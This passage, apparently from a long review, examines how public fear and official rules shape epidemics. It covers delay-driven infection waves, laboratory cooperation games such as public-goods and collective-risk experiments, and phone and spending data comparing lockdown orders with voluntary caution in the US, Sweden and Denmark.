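| 12 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 14 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 15.3 |

If people react to infections without delay, infections rise smoothly to the steady level. With a delay of one round, they overshoot it and then settle. With a delay of two rounds, they rise to more than four times the steady level before people react enough to stop the rise. People then stay frightened while infections collapse, relax too late, and start another wave. The waves continue for as long as few people are immune.

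Weitz and colleagues found the same effect when they added a hospital stay of 7 to 28 days before death, with longer stays producing larger waves. In *Societal self-regulation induces complex infection dynamics and chaos* (2023), Wagner, Bauer and colleagues found that delay alone can keep waves going only if people and governments can cut transmission enough to bring R below 1 but react slowly enough for a wave to build first. With no delay, infections in their model always settle at a steady level. The length of delay needed to sustain waves depends on how people respond. In *Public efforts to reduce disease transmission implied from a spatial game* (2021), infections settle at a steady level if the public responds weakly to them and its information is no more than about a month out of date.

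When seasonal changes and human reactions have effects of similar size, epidemics in Wagner and colleagues' model can become chaotic, and two almost identical starting points lead to clearly different outcomes after about 1.6 years. A society that tries to minimise the combined burden of infections and precautions may end up in this unpredictable range, because the response that minimises this burden is only just strong enough to stop a wave.

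Wagner and colleagues compared the model with records from northern countries. Influenza, which causes little alarm, usually came in one wave a year, while COVID-19 waves came at a rate of one to seven a year and in every season. This fits their explanation, but the COVID-19 records run from July 2020 to October 2021, a period that included mass vaccination campaigns, which could also have changed the timing.

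Infections can come in waves even when nobody is reacting to the disease, so waves alone do not prove that people became more careful. In the model in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026), infections rise and fall for a time without any change in behaviour. Awareness makes the waves longer and slower to fade, and it reduces the share of people infected in the long run from 5.8% to 1.6%. In the models in *Oscillations in epidemic models with spread of awareness* (Just, Saldaña and Xin, 2016), people gradually forget about the danger. This forgetting cannot sustain waves if all aware people behave alike, but it can if some are more willing than others to warn their neighbours.

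The waves would also look the same whether people became more careful on their own when deaths rose and less careful when deaths fell, or the government tightened and loosened its rules in response. Wagner and colleagues do not separate these two causes.

### Why R stays near 1

In the worked example, R returns to 1 even though nobody is aiming for that value. *The Economic Consequences of R̂ = 1* (Gans, 2020) derived a similar result from an economic model and proposed R = 1 as the starting point for analysing policies such as testing and masks.

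In *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)*, Manrubia and Zanette (2021) simulate an epidemic in which people bring R to 1 without coordinating or following official rules. Each of the ten million simulated people has a usual appetite for risk, which determines how often they expose themselves to infection. Everyone's appetite falls faster when more people are infected. Someone who takes a risk and escapes infection becomes bolder, up to their usual level.

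In one run of Manrubia and Zanette's model, people's reactions to the epidemic produced three waves. When people regained their confidence four times as fast, there were nine waves, each generally smaller than the one before. The more waves there were, the closer R came to 1 on average. Without those reactions, there was a single wave and R did not settle near 1. The boldest people tended to catch the disease first, which changed the mix of people left to infect.

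Manrubia and Zanette did not build a delay into their simulation, but people's willingness to take risks changes gradually, so behaviour still lags behind infections. The waves also shrink over time. Their results therefore need not conflict with Wagner and colleagues' finding that waves require a delay to persist.

They suggest this mechanism explains why R stayed around 1 in much of the world after the first few waves of COVID-19. It may, but an average near 1 is weak evidence for it, because any epidemic that neither explodes nor disappears must have an average R close to 1, whether the cause is fear, government orders, immunity or the weather. Even if infections grow tenfold over 20 rounds of transmission, R has averaged only about 1.12. Better evidence would be that R falls soon after deaths rise and recovers soon after they drop, in places where the rules have not changed.

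### Hospitals and the room for caution

*Interplay between risk perception, behaviour, and COVID-19 spread* (Dönges, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) bases its model on the number of patients in intensive care instead of deaths. In a repeated German survey, people reported avoiding private parties more often as intensive care filled up, with a correlation of 0.64 over 2020 and 2021, but avoidance levelled off when occupancy was very high. Dönges and colleagues suggest that by then willing people had done all they could and the rest were not going to change. Vaccination also seemed to respond to intensive-care occupancy, following it in Romania with a delay of about 25 days.

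They used these patterns to simulate the winter of 2021–22 in a central European country where 60% of people were vaccinated. The simulation covered five levels of rules, each of which left a different amount of room for voluntary caution. In the table below, the higher figure is the share of normal contacts that remains when intensive care is empty, and the lower figure is the share when it is very full.

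| Rules | At work | At school | In the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60–100% | 80–100% | 60–100% |
| Moderate (middle level) | 25–50% | 25–50% | 50–90% |
| Strong | 25–50% | 10–25% | 10–20% |

Strong rules reduce the room for voluntary caution in the community from 40 percentage points to 10, because people cannot choose to avoid gatherings that are already banned. In schools, moderate rules slightly increase that room, because Dönges and colleagues assume that schools can encourage children to take precautions but cannot force them to.

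With no rules, infections rose so fast that intensive care was overwhelmed before people had reacted enough. Strong rules kept infections low over the winter, but they also left people with less immunity from past infection and less reason to get vaccinated. When the rules ended around March, a large wave followed. Under moderate rules, people had the time and freedom to adjust, and intensive care stayed within capacity throughout.

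This is a good argument that rules can be too strict as well as too weak, but it depends on the study's assumptions. Dönges and colleagues took the general shape of the response from the survey but chose the ranges in the table themselves. They also kept the rules fixed all winter, even when hospitals were overflowing, which they acknowledge no government would do. Their case against strong rules relies partly on a vaccine that people could be persuaded to take, and there was no vaccine in early 2020. When they introduced the Omicron variant, which spreads faster among people with some immunity, cases surged under every level of rules except the strictest.

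Contreras and colleagues, whose review shares several authors with Dönges and colleagues' study, report that short, strict lockdowns reduced infections more effectively than long periods of moderate rules, because people had less time to tire of them. This is compatible with Dönges and colleagues' finding, because the strong rules in their model last for months and the model leaves out fatigue.

According to the review, public caution and official rules can either reinforce or counteract each other. Voluntary mask-wearing and hygiene added to the effect of official measures in the first wave of COVID-19. But in 2021, some vaccinated people went back to their normal number of contacts, which offset part of the vaccine's benefit. The Netherlands had a large peak in infections that July after it briefly lifted distancing rules for people with a digital COVID certificate. Contreras and colleagues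 think researchers understand these mechanisms but cannot easily predict how they will combine in a particular society.

They also describe a problem for governments whose measures succeed. When infections are low, few people know anyone who is ill, and they may conclude that the rules were an overreaction. People in the worked example relax because they are in fact safer, but people in this situation may also underestimate the danger that would return if the rules ended.

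### Motives and endurance

None of these models can show whether people respond out of fear, concern for others or compliance with official advice. Dönges and colleagues themselves give two reasons to watch intensive care: a full ward is a sign that someone close to you may fall seriously ill and that the government may soon impose new rules.

People's reasons for being cautious affect how they respond when circumstances change. Suppose a healthy 25-year-old has been avoiding parties and her grandparents are then vaccinated. If she stayed home to protect them, she will probably start going out again, but if she was afraid for herself, she may not. A model fitted to her earlier behaviour would make the same prediction whichever reason she had. It would be even less useful for a catastrophe such as a nuclear exchange, which allows almost no time to react.

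It is also hard to separate the effects of public caution and government action. Kwuimy, Nazari and colleagues (2020), in *Nonlinear dynamic analysis of an epidemiological model for COVID-19 including public behavior*, used separate terms for government action and public response in their equations. But when they fitted a model to South Korean data, they estimated only the overall rates at which people became infected and stopped being infectious, before and after the start of March 2020. The fit therefore does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

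Contreras and colleagues warn that a change of policy can alter the behaviour on which a model's predictions rely, a related problem that economists call the Lucas critique. A model fitted while people were keeping their distance by choice may therefore give misleading predictions of what would happen without official rules.

The models also cannot establish how long caution lasts. Weitz and colleagues compared their model with phone data from 17 American states. If people respond only to current deaths, they should start moving around more after deaths peak. But in nearly all of the states, people started moving around more while deaths were still rising.

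Fatigue could explain this, and the model fits better when it includes a fatigue term. The outcome then depends on whether people keep up other precautions. If they go out more without other precautions, infections grow until immunity stops them. Deaths can still peak and decline if people wear masks and keep their distance when they go out. Phone data alone cannot distinguish these cases, because they record a trip to a shop but not whether the shopper wore a mask.

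## Laboratory games about cooperation and shared loss

Researchers can isolate some of people's motives in a laboratory, which they cannot do with phone records. They set the payoff for each choice, keep the players anonymous and pay them real money at the end. Players who cooperate when it costs them money must have some motive other than their own earnings.

### The public goods game

The standard game has four players. Each receives 20 tokens, which the researchers later exchange for cash, and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whoever put it there. If a player contributes g and the whole group contributes G, then:

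player's payoff = 20 − g + 0.4G

This game is the village mask problem with four residents. When a player contributes a token, she gives up 1 and each of the four players receives 0.4. She therefore loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three get 24 each and the free-rider gets 44.

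In a public goods game, players who cared only about money would contribute nothing. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 such experiments in which players initially contributed an average of 40 to 60% of their tokens. In the final round, 73% of the 1,042 players contributed nothing.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, offer an explanation for this decline. They asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die then selected one player in each group whose answers set her actual contribution, so careless answers could cost money. The game was played only once, so nobody could gain by setting a good example.

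Half of the students were conditional cooperators. Most of these gave somewhat less than the others did, and only four students matched the others exactly at every level. Thirteen students, or about 30%, entered zero in all 21 boxes. Another six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more.

One free-rider can drive down a whole group's contributions even if everyone else is willing to match the average of what the others give. Suppose three players start by contributing 12 tokens each and the fourth never contributes. Each of the three sees that the other players gave 8 on average, so she gives 8 in the next round. The average she then sees is 5.3, and by the sixth round she is giving fewer than 2, although none of the three has become more selfish. Fischbacher and colleagues conclude that free-riding will be widespread among people who interact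 anonymously, even if most of them are conditional cooperators.

### Punishment by other players

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds of the game above without punishment and ten with it. Some students played the punishment rounds first, and others played them second. In the punishment rounds, players saw what each member of their group had contributed and could assign penalty points. Each point reduced the target's earnings for the round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten cost 30.

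Some students stayed with the same three people throughout, while others joined a new group every round. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

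Players punished each other even though it made no financial sense, least of all in the last round. In the groups that stayed together, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two thirds of her earnings for the round to punishment. After being punished, players who had kept some of their tokens contributed more in the next round in 89% of cases.

Contributions also jumped as soon as players moved to the rounds with punishment, before anyone could have been punished. Free-riders may have feared a penalty, and conditional cooperators may have expected that fear to make free-riders contribute. Levi thinks penalties reassure willing taxpayers in this second way. The experiment doesn't show how much of the jump came from each effect.

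At first, groups earned less with punishment than without it. This lasted until the fourth round in groups that stayed together and until the last two rounds in groups whose members changed. In the final round, punishment raised earnings by roughly 20% in the groups that stayed together and 10% in the changing groups.

The computer told these players exactly what everyone had contributed, information that a city's residents don't have in an epidemic. Punishing free-riders is also a contribution to a public good, since one person pays for it and everyone benefits from the better behaviour. In groups of four, enough students were willing to pay, out of anger or principle. In a large population, people may leave punishment to somebody else, which is one reason to have a state do it.

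### Choosing to live with penalties

Penalties can make people cooperate, but those people might still prefer to live without them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006). They put 84 people into groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, each player chose between a community in which members could reward and punish each other and one in which they could not. The players in each community then played a public goods game together.

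The share of participants who chose the community with sanctions rose from 37% in the first round to 93% in the last. By then, its members were contributing 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earning about a fifth more than members of the other community, who were contributing 3.2.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The results met all their criteria for a successful replication in Bologna, Nuremberg, Utrecht, Valencia and Zurich. In Oxford, only 64% of players chose sanctions in the last round, and earnings were not clearly higher with sanctions in Oxford or Warsaw. But contributions were much higher with sanctions in all seven cities, which is strong evidence by the standards of laboratory research.

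In every city, the community with sanctions earned less at first, and players moved towards it as they saw its results improve. A government that introduces penalties in an emergency may likewise have to ask for patience before results improve. Players could also change communities every round, whereas people who dislike a national lockdown can seldom leave the country and may disobey or protest instead.

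### The collective-risk game

In a public goods game, each contribution makes everyone a little better off. But a group that does almost enough to prevent a catastrophe may still lose everything. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) designed a game with this feature in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*.

Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and the target is €120, or an average of €2 per player per round. If the group reaches the target, the players keep what they did not contribute, and the researchers spend the common account on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group misses it, the players lose their remaining money with a probability they know from the start. Milinski and colleagues ran the game with ten groups at each of three levels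 of risk.

| Risk of loss if the group misses the target | Expected money per player if all pay €20 | Expected money per player if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The most worrying result came at a 90% risk of loss, where half of the groups failed even though every player was much better off if the group succeeded. The failed groups generally came close to the €120 target, which made the failure worse. If a group stops at €114, its members have paid an average of €19 each and can expect to keep only €2.10 of their remaining €21, compared with €4 if nobody had paid anything. Players are tempted to wait for others to fill the gap because a player who contributes nothing keeps the full €40 if the other five pay €24 each.

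The failures at 10% risk are easier to defend. Missing the target costs a player with €40 an expected €4, so paying €20 to prevent it is a bad bargain financially. The game therefore doesn't show that people ignore a 10% risk of disaster. It also doesn't test precautions that cost a small fraction of what they protect, as many real precautions against unlikely catastrophes do.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which has AI language models play a version of the game, similarly summarises the research on people as showing that groups reach the target mostly when the risk is high, and that inequality and communication affect how often they succeed. The AI models' play is weak evidence of how frightened people would behave.

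Inequality affects who pays as well as whether the group succeeds. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) compared the original 90% game with one in which players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. The poorer players bore a disproportionate share of the cost, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) found the same. Poorer players may therefore have good reason to resent the arrangement even when the group reaches the target.

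Other researchers changed how the players were organised. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) tested groups of 3, 7 and 11 people and found that even very limited communication helped. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* (2022) gave nine players a target of €180 and either kept them together or split them into three subgroups. The results favoured Ostrom's idea of tackling a large problem through several smaller units. Both findings are encouraging, though subgroups of three are very small.

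### Uncertainty about the threshold

Players in the original collective-risk game knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but with many dangers nobody knows how much is needed. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared uncertainty about the required contribution with uncertainty about how bad the loss would be.

The experiment had 400 students in Magdeburg play in groups of ten. Each player had €31 and could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each player. In the basic version, every player lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Before deciding how many chips to buy, the players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding.

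If all ten players buy 15 chips each, each spends €6, receives €7.50 from the group's chips and finishes with €32.50. If one of them buys none, she saves €6 but triggers the disaster, which costs her €15, and she loses another 75 cents from the missing chips. Buying chips is therefore in each player's own financial interest, as long as she is confident that the others will buy theirs.

In a second version, a spinning wheel set the loss at anywhere from €10 to €20 after the players had contributed. In a third, the loss was €15, but the wheel set the threshold at anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the fourth, both the loss and the threshold were uncertain.

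| What the players did not know | Average chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Size of the loss and threshold | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but cooperation broke down in groups that did not know the threshold for avoiding disaster. In 16 of these 20 groups, the players bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it. Even the most successful group faced an 80% chance of disaster.

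The payoffs explain most of the difference. When the threshold is uncertain, the group does best by buying 200 chips, which guarantees safety. But each of the last 100 chips lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Including the ordinary 5-cent return, an expensive chip costs €1 and returns 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the group as a whole. Buying one therefore helps the group but loses the buyer money, as in the public goods game. If every player therefore buys only the ten cheap chips, the group has 100 and disaster is certain. The cheap chips then do nothing to prevent it, and each returns its buyer only 5 of the 10 cents it costs.

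The players did better than this reasoning predicts, since more than a third of them bought exactly the ten cheap chips, but their generosity did not help against the disaster.

Players also broke their pledges more often when the threshold was uncertain. When the threshold was known, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82% contributed less. Groups in that version proposed an average target of 166 chips, pledged about 158 and contributed 77. Barrett and Dannenberg see a parallel with climate negotiations, in which countries had agreed on a goal and then pledged too little to meet it.

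Barrett and Dannenberg's groups did much better with a known threshold than Milinski and colleagues' groups did at 90% risk. Barrett and Dannenberg credit communication and a cost that was low compared with the loss. Two groups still failed when both the threshold and the loss were known, each because one person bought far fewer chips than pledged.

Uncertainty about a threshold does not have to disappear completely for people to cooperate. In theory, there is a dividing line, and Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested it in the laboratory. The figures from the 2012 game show where such a line would lie. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range W chips wide, the last expensive chip is worth buying when:

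15/W + 0.05 ≥ 1

This requires W, the width of the range, to be no more than about 16. A range of 142 to 158 would be just narrow enough, but 100 to 200 is six times too wide, and even halving it would not change a selfish player's decision. Groups in the 2014 experiment likewise often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small and almost never did when it was large.

Research into a threshold may therefore add little cooperation until the threshold is known very precisely. In two theoretical models, which involved no real people, players can pay for information before they act. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) covers information about the probability of loss, and *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) covers information about the threshold. In the second model, a player who pays learns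 the exact threshold, which Barrett and Dannenberg doubt climate scientists can ever provide. They recommend treaties that give countries another reason to take part, such as trade restrictions on those that stay out.

This finding depends on a sharp threshold. In an epidemic, each avoided infection does some good even if R stays above 1, and a slightly late response is still better than none. Hospital capacity is more like the game's threshold, because the death rate may rise steeply once intensive care is full.

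### Leaving something for later groups

In these games, the losses fall on the players themselves. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) instead studied people who could harm only those who came after them. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. Later players cannot reward or punish earlier ones.

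When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the resource. Most were willing to save it, but a minority took far more than their share. For example, if three players take 10 units each and two take 20, the total is 70 and the next group gets nothing.

Hauser and colleagues then had the players vote. Each proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal. With proposals of 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20, the median is 10, so the players take 50 in total and the resource survives. Groups that voted consistently saved the resource. Voting restrained the greedy players and assured the conditional cooperators that their restraint would not be wasted.

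The vote preserved the resource only when it bound every player. If the two greediest players in the example are free to take 20 units each, the other three can save the resource only by limiting themselves to about 3 each.

This is the clearest experimental case for binding rules over voluntary restraint, but it assumes that at least three of the five players want to protect people they will never meet. If three voted for 20 units, all five would take that amount and empty the pool. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* gives some reason to doubt that most players would choose restraint. It describes a climate game in which each player earned a €45 bonus if the group contributed more than half of its money, and groups were less successful when the benefit lay further in the future. In the voting game, a computer also carried out the players' decision,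 and no government can count on such automatic compliance.

### From the laboratory to a real catastrophe

The stakes in these experiments are small, and it is unknown whether this makes the results overstate or understate how much people would cooperate in a real catastrophe. Fehr and Gächter's students earned about $32 for two hours, and nobody in the collective-risk game could lose more than the €40 that the researchers had provided. Fear of a real danger might make people more cooperative. But real precautions can cost a month's wages, and someone who gives up €20 of a researcher's money might not give up that much of their own.

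Most of the players were students in European universities. That is slowly changing. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) recruited people online for a flood game in which groups of five had to contribute 60% of their tokens. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against assuming that even their own well-replicated result holds in places with different cultural traditions. They also leave open whether mutual punishment would sustain cooperation more or less easily in larger populations.

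A more serious difference from the public's behaviour in a pandemic is that players in these games cannot protect only themselves, as a frightened person can by staying at home. The games are therefore a poor guide to voluntary caution at the height of an outbreak. They are a better guide to an infected person's decision to isolate or to cuts in carbon emissions.

The players also know the rules and accept that the danger is real. Those in Magdeburg could not dismiss the €15 loss as a hoax. They get practice too, which matters because punishment brought a net benefit only after several rounds. People may learn in this way over successive waves of an epidemic, but they would not have that chance in a nuclear war.

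Small groups are less of a drawback for studying how governments deal with each other. Ten players in a threshold game are more like ten states in a negotiation than ten million households, and one defector can ruin the result in both the game and the negotiation. But players mostly decide for themselves, without having to answer to voters as ministers do.

*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016) reports a collective-risk game played by 630 students. In one version, players chose representatives to contribute on their behalf. They tended to choose people who held back contributions, which pressed the other representatives to make up the shortfall. This could benefit the group that elected such a person, if the other representatives gave in. Representatives could spend their group's money directly, without having to persuade its members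 to comply.

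## What phone and death records show about orders and voluntary caution

Researchers have used phone location records to see when people began to protect themselves in 2020 and to separate the effects of fear from those of the law.

Goolsbee and Syverson made the best-known attempt to separate the effect of orders from that of voluntary caution. They used data from almost 45 million phones, about 10% of American devices, to count weekly visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries from the start of March to mid-May 2020. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and they found that orders to stay at home explained only 7 of those points.

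### Comparing businesses across a border

Simply comparing businesses with and without an order in force overstates how much orders reduced visits. This comparison gives a drop of about half, but that figure includes much of the effect of fear, because the deaths that led officials to issue orders also frightened customers.

Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work. Illinois issued its stay-at-home order on 20 March and Wisconsin waited until the following week, so for several days similar shops a short drive apart were under different rules. Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just across the border in Iowa, never were. People on the two sides presumably had much the same fear of infection. Visits collapsed on both sides, and businesses under an order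 had only about 7% fewer visits than those without one.

The 7% is a share of the visits that would have remained without an order. Suppose a shop had 100 visitors a week before the pandemic and, at the worst point, would have had 44 without an order and 41 with one. The order then accounts for about 3 of the roughly 60 lost visits, or 3% of normal trade, which is less than the headline 7%.

The result is similar whether one side of the border never had an order or imposed one later. Visits fell by about 8% when governments imposed orders and rose by about 5% when they repealed them, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Customers did not travel further once an order began, so they probably weren't crossing the border to shop.

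Customers appear to have been afraid of infection. Visits fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths. At the lowest point, the busiest fifth of businesses had lost over 70% of their visits and the quietest fifth only about 45%, which is consistent with people avoiding crowds. Rules still had a large effect on where people went. Goolsbee and Syverson estimate that restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30% and increased visits to food shops by 27%.

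### What the border comparison misses

A comparison across a border cannot show the effect of anything that changed behaviour equally on both sides. The American president declared a national emergency on 13 March, and many places without a stay-at-home order had already closed their schools. The 7% therefore measures what a stay-at-home order added to everything else governments had said and done.

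A county's order can also reduce movement in neighbouring counties. Elenev, Quintero and colleagues (2021), in *Direct and Spillover Effects from Staggered Adoption of Health Policies*, studied American counties in groups of three: one that issued an order, a neighbour that had not yet issued one, and a county on the neighbour's far side. Compared with the third county, movement in the neighbour fell a third to a half as much as it did in the county under the order.

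If the same was true in the commuting zones, the 7% gap understates the effect of an order. The order would have cut visits by about 10% if the neighbours cut theirs by a third as much, or by about 14% if they cut theirs by half as much. Even a 14% cut is far too small to explain most of a 60% fall.

Elenev and colleagues found that some of the fall in movement in neighbouring counties came from fewer visitors from the county under the order, but more came from residents going out less within their own county. The effect was concentrated in counties that shared local news media with the county under the order. People there seem to have heard about the order and concluded that the danger was greater than they had thought. The journal version, *Staggered Health Policy Adoption* (Elenev, Quintero and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern.

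Whether this counts as an effect of the law is partly a matter of definition. No order applied to the neighbours, so their caution was voluntary, but they would probably have gone out more that week if the county next door had not issued its order.

The same question applies to emergency declarations, because they warn people without requiring them to stay at home. Gupta, Simon and Wing (2020), in *Mandated and Voluntary Social Distancing during the COVID-19 Epidemic*, used an index of how many phones gathered in the same places. The index fell from 194 at the start of March to 52 in mid-April. They estimate that without state emergency declarations it would have fallen only to 145, so the declarations account for 65% of the fall.

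That figure is probably too high. Nearly every state declared an emergency in just over two weeks, so by mid-April no states without a declaration were left for comparison. The effect was also much smaller on other measures. Declarations reduced the share of phones that left home by 13% after 20 days, compared with 52% for the gathering index.

The evidence that people acted before the strictest orders is stronger. Average time at home rose from 9.1 to 13.6 hours a day between the start of March and mid-April, according to Brookings' *Mandated and voluntary social distancing during the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020). Movement fell almost as much in states that never ordered people to stay at home as in states that did. Gupta and colleagues reviewed the early research and found that most studies estimated that a stay-at-home order reduced movement by 5 to 10% in its first week.

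An order might matter more in a catastrophe that produces no early deaths, because it could be the first convincing sign of danger.

### Why other studies find larger effects

Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues (2020), economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found a much larger role for official measures in an analysis of 128 countries. They estimated how movement changed when governments tightened their rules, holding case numbers constant, and when cases rose, holding the rules constant. They used the second change as their measure of voluntary caution.

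A full lockdown reduced movement by about 25% within a week, while a doubling of daily cases reduced it by about 2% after a month. Ten doublings, which take daily cases from 10 to about 10,000, would therefore reduce movement by about 20%. Over the first three months of each country's epidemic, lockdowns and voluntary caution contributed about equally to the fall in movement.

Much of the difference from the American estimate comes from what "lockdown" covers. Caselli and colleagues use it for a package of measures, including school closures, business closures, travel restrictions and stay-at-home orders. Goolsbee and Syverson's main estimate covers only stay-at-home orders, which usually came after the other measures. Caselli and colleagues also found that stay-at-home orders had only a modest effect once the other measures were in place.

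They also acknowledge that they may underestimate voluntary caution. People may stay at home because a health official makes an announcement or a celebrity falls ill, even if local cases are not rising. Their method also removes the effect of anything that influenced all countries on the same day, including a worldwide surge of fear.

To check whether fear explained the result, IMF researchers looked at regions with few cases in countries that had locked down nationally because of outbreaks elsewhere. People in these regions had less to fear locally, yet the estimated effect of lockdown was about 10 percentage points larger, according to the IMF's technical annex. This is good evidence that lockdowns had an effect of their own, although a national lockdown may also have alarmed people in places the virus had barely reached.

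The annex also reports no clear difference between countries with high and low levels of trust or altruism in how movement responded to rising cases. These measures of social attitudes date from 2012, however, and are weak evidence of how much people trusted a particular government in 2020.

Boston University's *Hey Google, Which Social Distancing Policies Work Best?* summarises two studies of Google's movement data that also found orders had a large effect. In the United States, stay-at-home orders reduced time away from home by 29%, on top of earlier reductions of 10% after emergency declarations and 25% after other distancing rules. Across 27 European countries, stay-at-home orders reduced it by an average of 16.7%.

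| Study | Measures covered | Comparison | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee and Syverson | Stay-at-home orders | Similar US businesses in the same commuting zone and week | About 7% of visits |
| Gupta and colleagues' review | Stay-at-home orders | Mostly US places before and after orders | 5–10% of movement in the first week |
| Caselli and colleagues | All lockdown measures together | 128 countries, at a given number of cases | About 25% of movement within a week |
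| US study summarised by Boston University | Stay-at-home orders | US states with different policies | 29% of time away from home |
| European study summarised by Boston University | Stay-at-home orders | 27 countries with different policies | 16.7% of time away from home |

The 29% estimate is the hardest to reconcile with the border evidence, because both concern the same kind of order in the same country. Comparing whole states is more likely to mix up the effect of the law with the effect of fear, because New York, for example, had both a strict order and a terrible outbreak. The border comparison instead understates the effect, because it misses the order's effect on neighbouring areas. The effect of a stay-at-home order in the United States was therefore probably between 7% and 29%, and most likely nearer 7%.

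Three studies also disagree about what happened when rules ended, though in all of them ending the rules did not by itself bring back normal life. Goolsbee and Syverson found that repealing an order had about the same effect as imposing one, in reverse. In the IMF analysis, imposing a full lockdown cut movement by about 26% in a week, but lifting one raised it by only about 18%. Gupta and colleagues found that reopening explained 31% of the increase in the share of people leaving home and none of the increase in gathering.

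### Sweden and Denmark

Sweden and Denmark are neighbours with similar incomes and health systems, but Denmark closed schools and many businesses in March 2020 while Sweden relied mainly on advice.

*Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity during the COVID-19 pandemic in Scandinavia* (Andersen, Hansen, Johannesen and Sheridan, 2020) uses a bank's records to compare its customers' spending in Denmark and Sweden. Spending fell by about 29% in Denmark and 25% in Sweden, so Danish law seems to account for only about 4 percentage points of Denmark's fall, a result much like the American one.

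Young adults cut their spending more in Denmark than in Sweden, but people over 70 cut theirs more in Sweden. Young people were in little danger, so they had less reason to stay home without a law. Older Swedes may have been more careful because the virus was spreading more widely around them, which is the kind of substitution the feedback models predict.

Although spending was similar in Sweden and Denmark, COVID-19 had killed about five times as many people per head in Sweden by the summer of 2020. Swedes also moved around more than people in any other European Union country in the study that Boston University summarises. They cut their time away from home by 20%, compared with 70% in Spain.

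*The lockdown effect* (Born, Dietrich and Müller, 2021) estimates that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced Swedish infections in the first half of 2020 by about 75% and deaths by 38%. It compares Sweden with data from other European countries, combined to match Sweden's epidemic until those countries locked down. An early version of the study found no clear effect. According to the later version, this was because the benefit took three to four weeks to appear.

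Sweden looks better over a longer period. Its excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 was lower than that of Britain, Italy or Spain, and several estimates that include 2022 put it among the lowest in Europe. Supporters of Sweden's policy tend to compare it with western Europe over several years, while critics compare it with its Nordic neighbours in the first year. The critics' comparison is better for judging the first wave, because the Nordic countries are more alike and vaccines had not yet reduced the danger. But it includes only a handful of countries, and Sweden may have had more undetected infections than Denmark when its neighbours closed down.

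Sweden's official commission on the pandemic concluded in 2022 that relying on voluntary measures was broadly right, but that the government should have taken stronger action in February and March 2020. The Swedish case suggests that advice can change behaviour a great deal, and that the change can still be too small or too late to prevent many deaths.

### R near 1 across the world

The feedback models predict that caution will bring R towards 1 under many different policies. Death records seemed at first to confirm this. Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2020), in *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19*, found that rapid growth in daily deaths ended within 20 to 30 days of a place's 25th death in every country and American state they studied, although initial growth rates differed widely. Growth then stayed around zero or below, and they inferred that R had stayed close to 1 virtually everywhere after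 the first month.

They warned that researchers who ignored this pattern might overstate the importance of official measures. Most governments introduced their main rules in that first month. If R was going to fall to about 1 anyway, almost any rule would seem to have worked in a study that compared the weeks before and after it.

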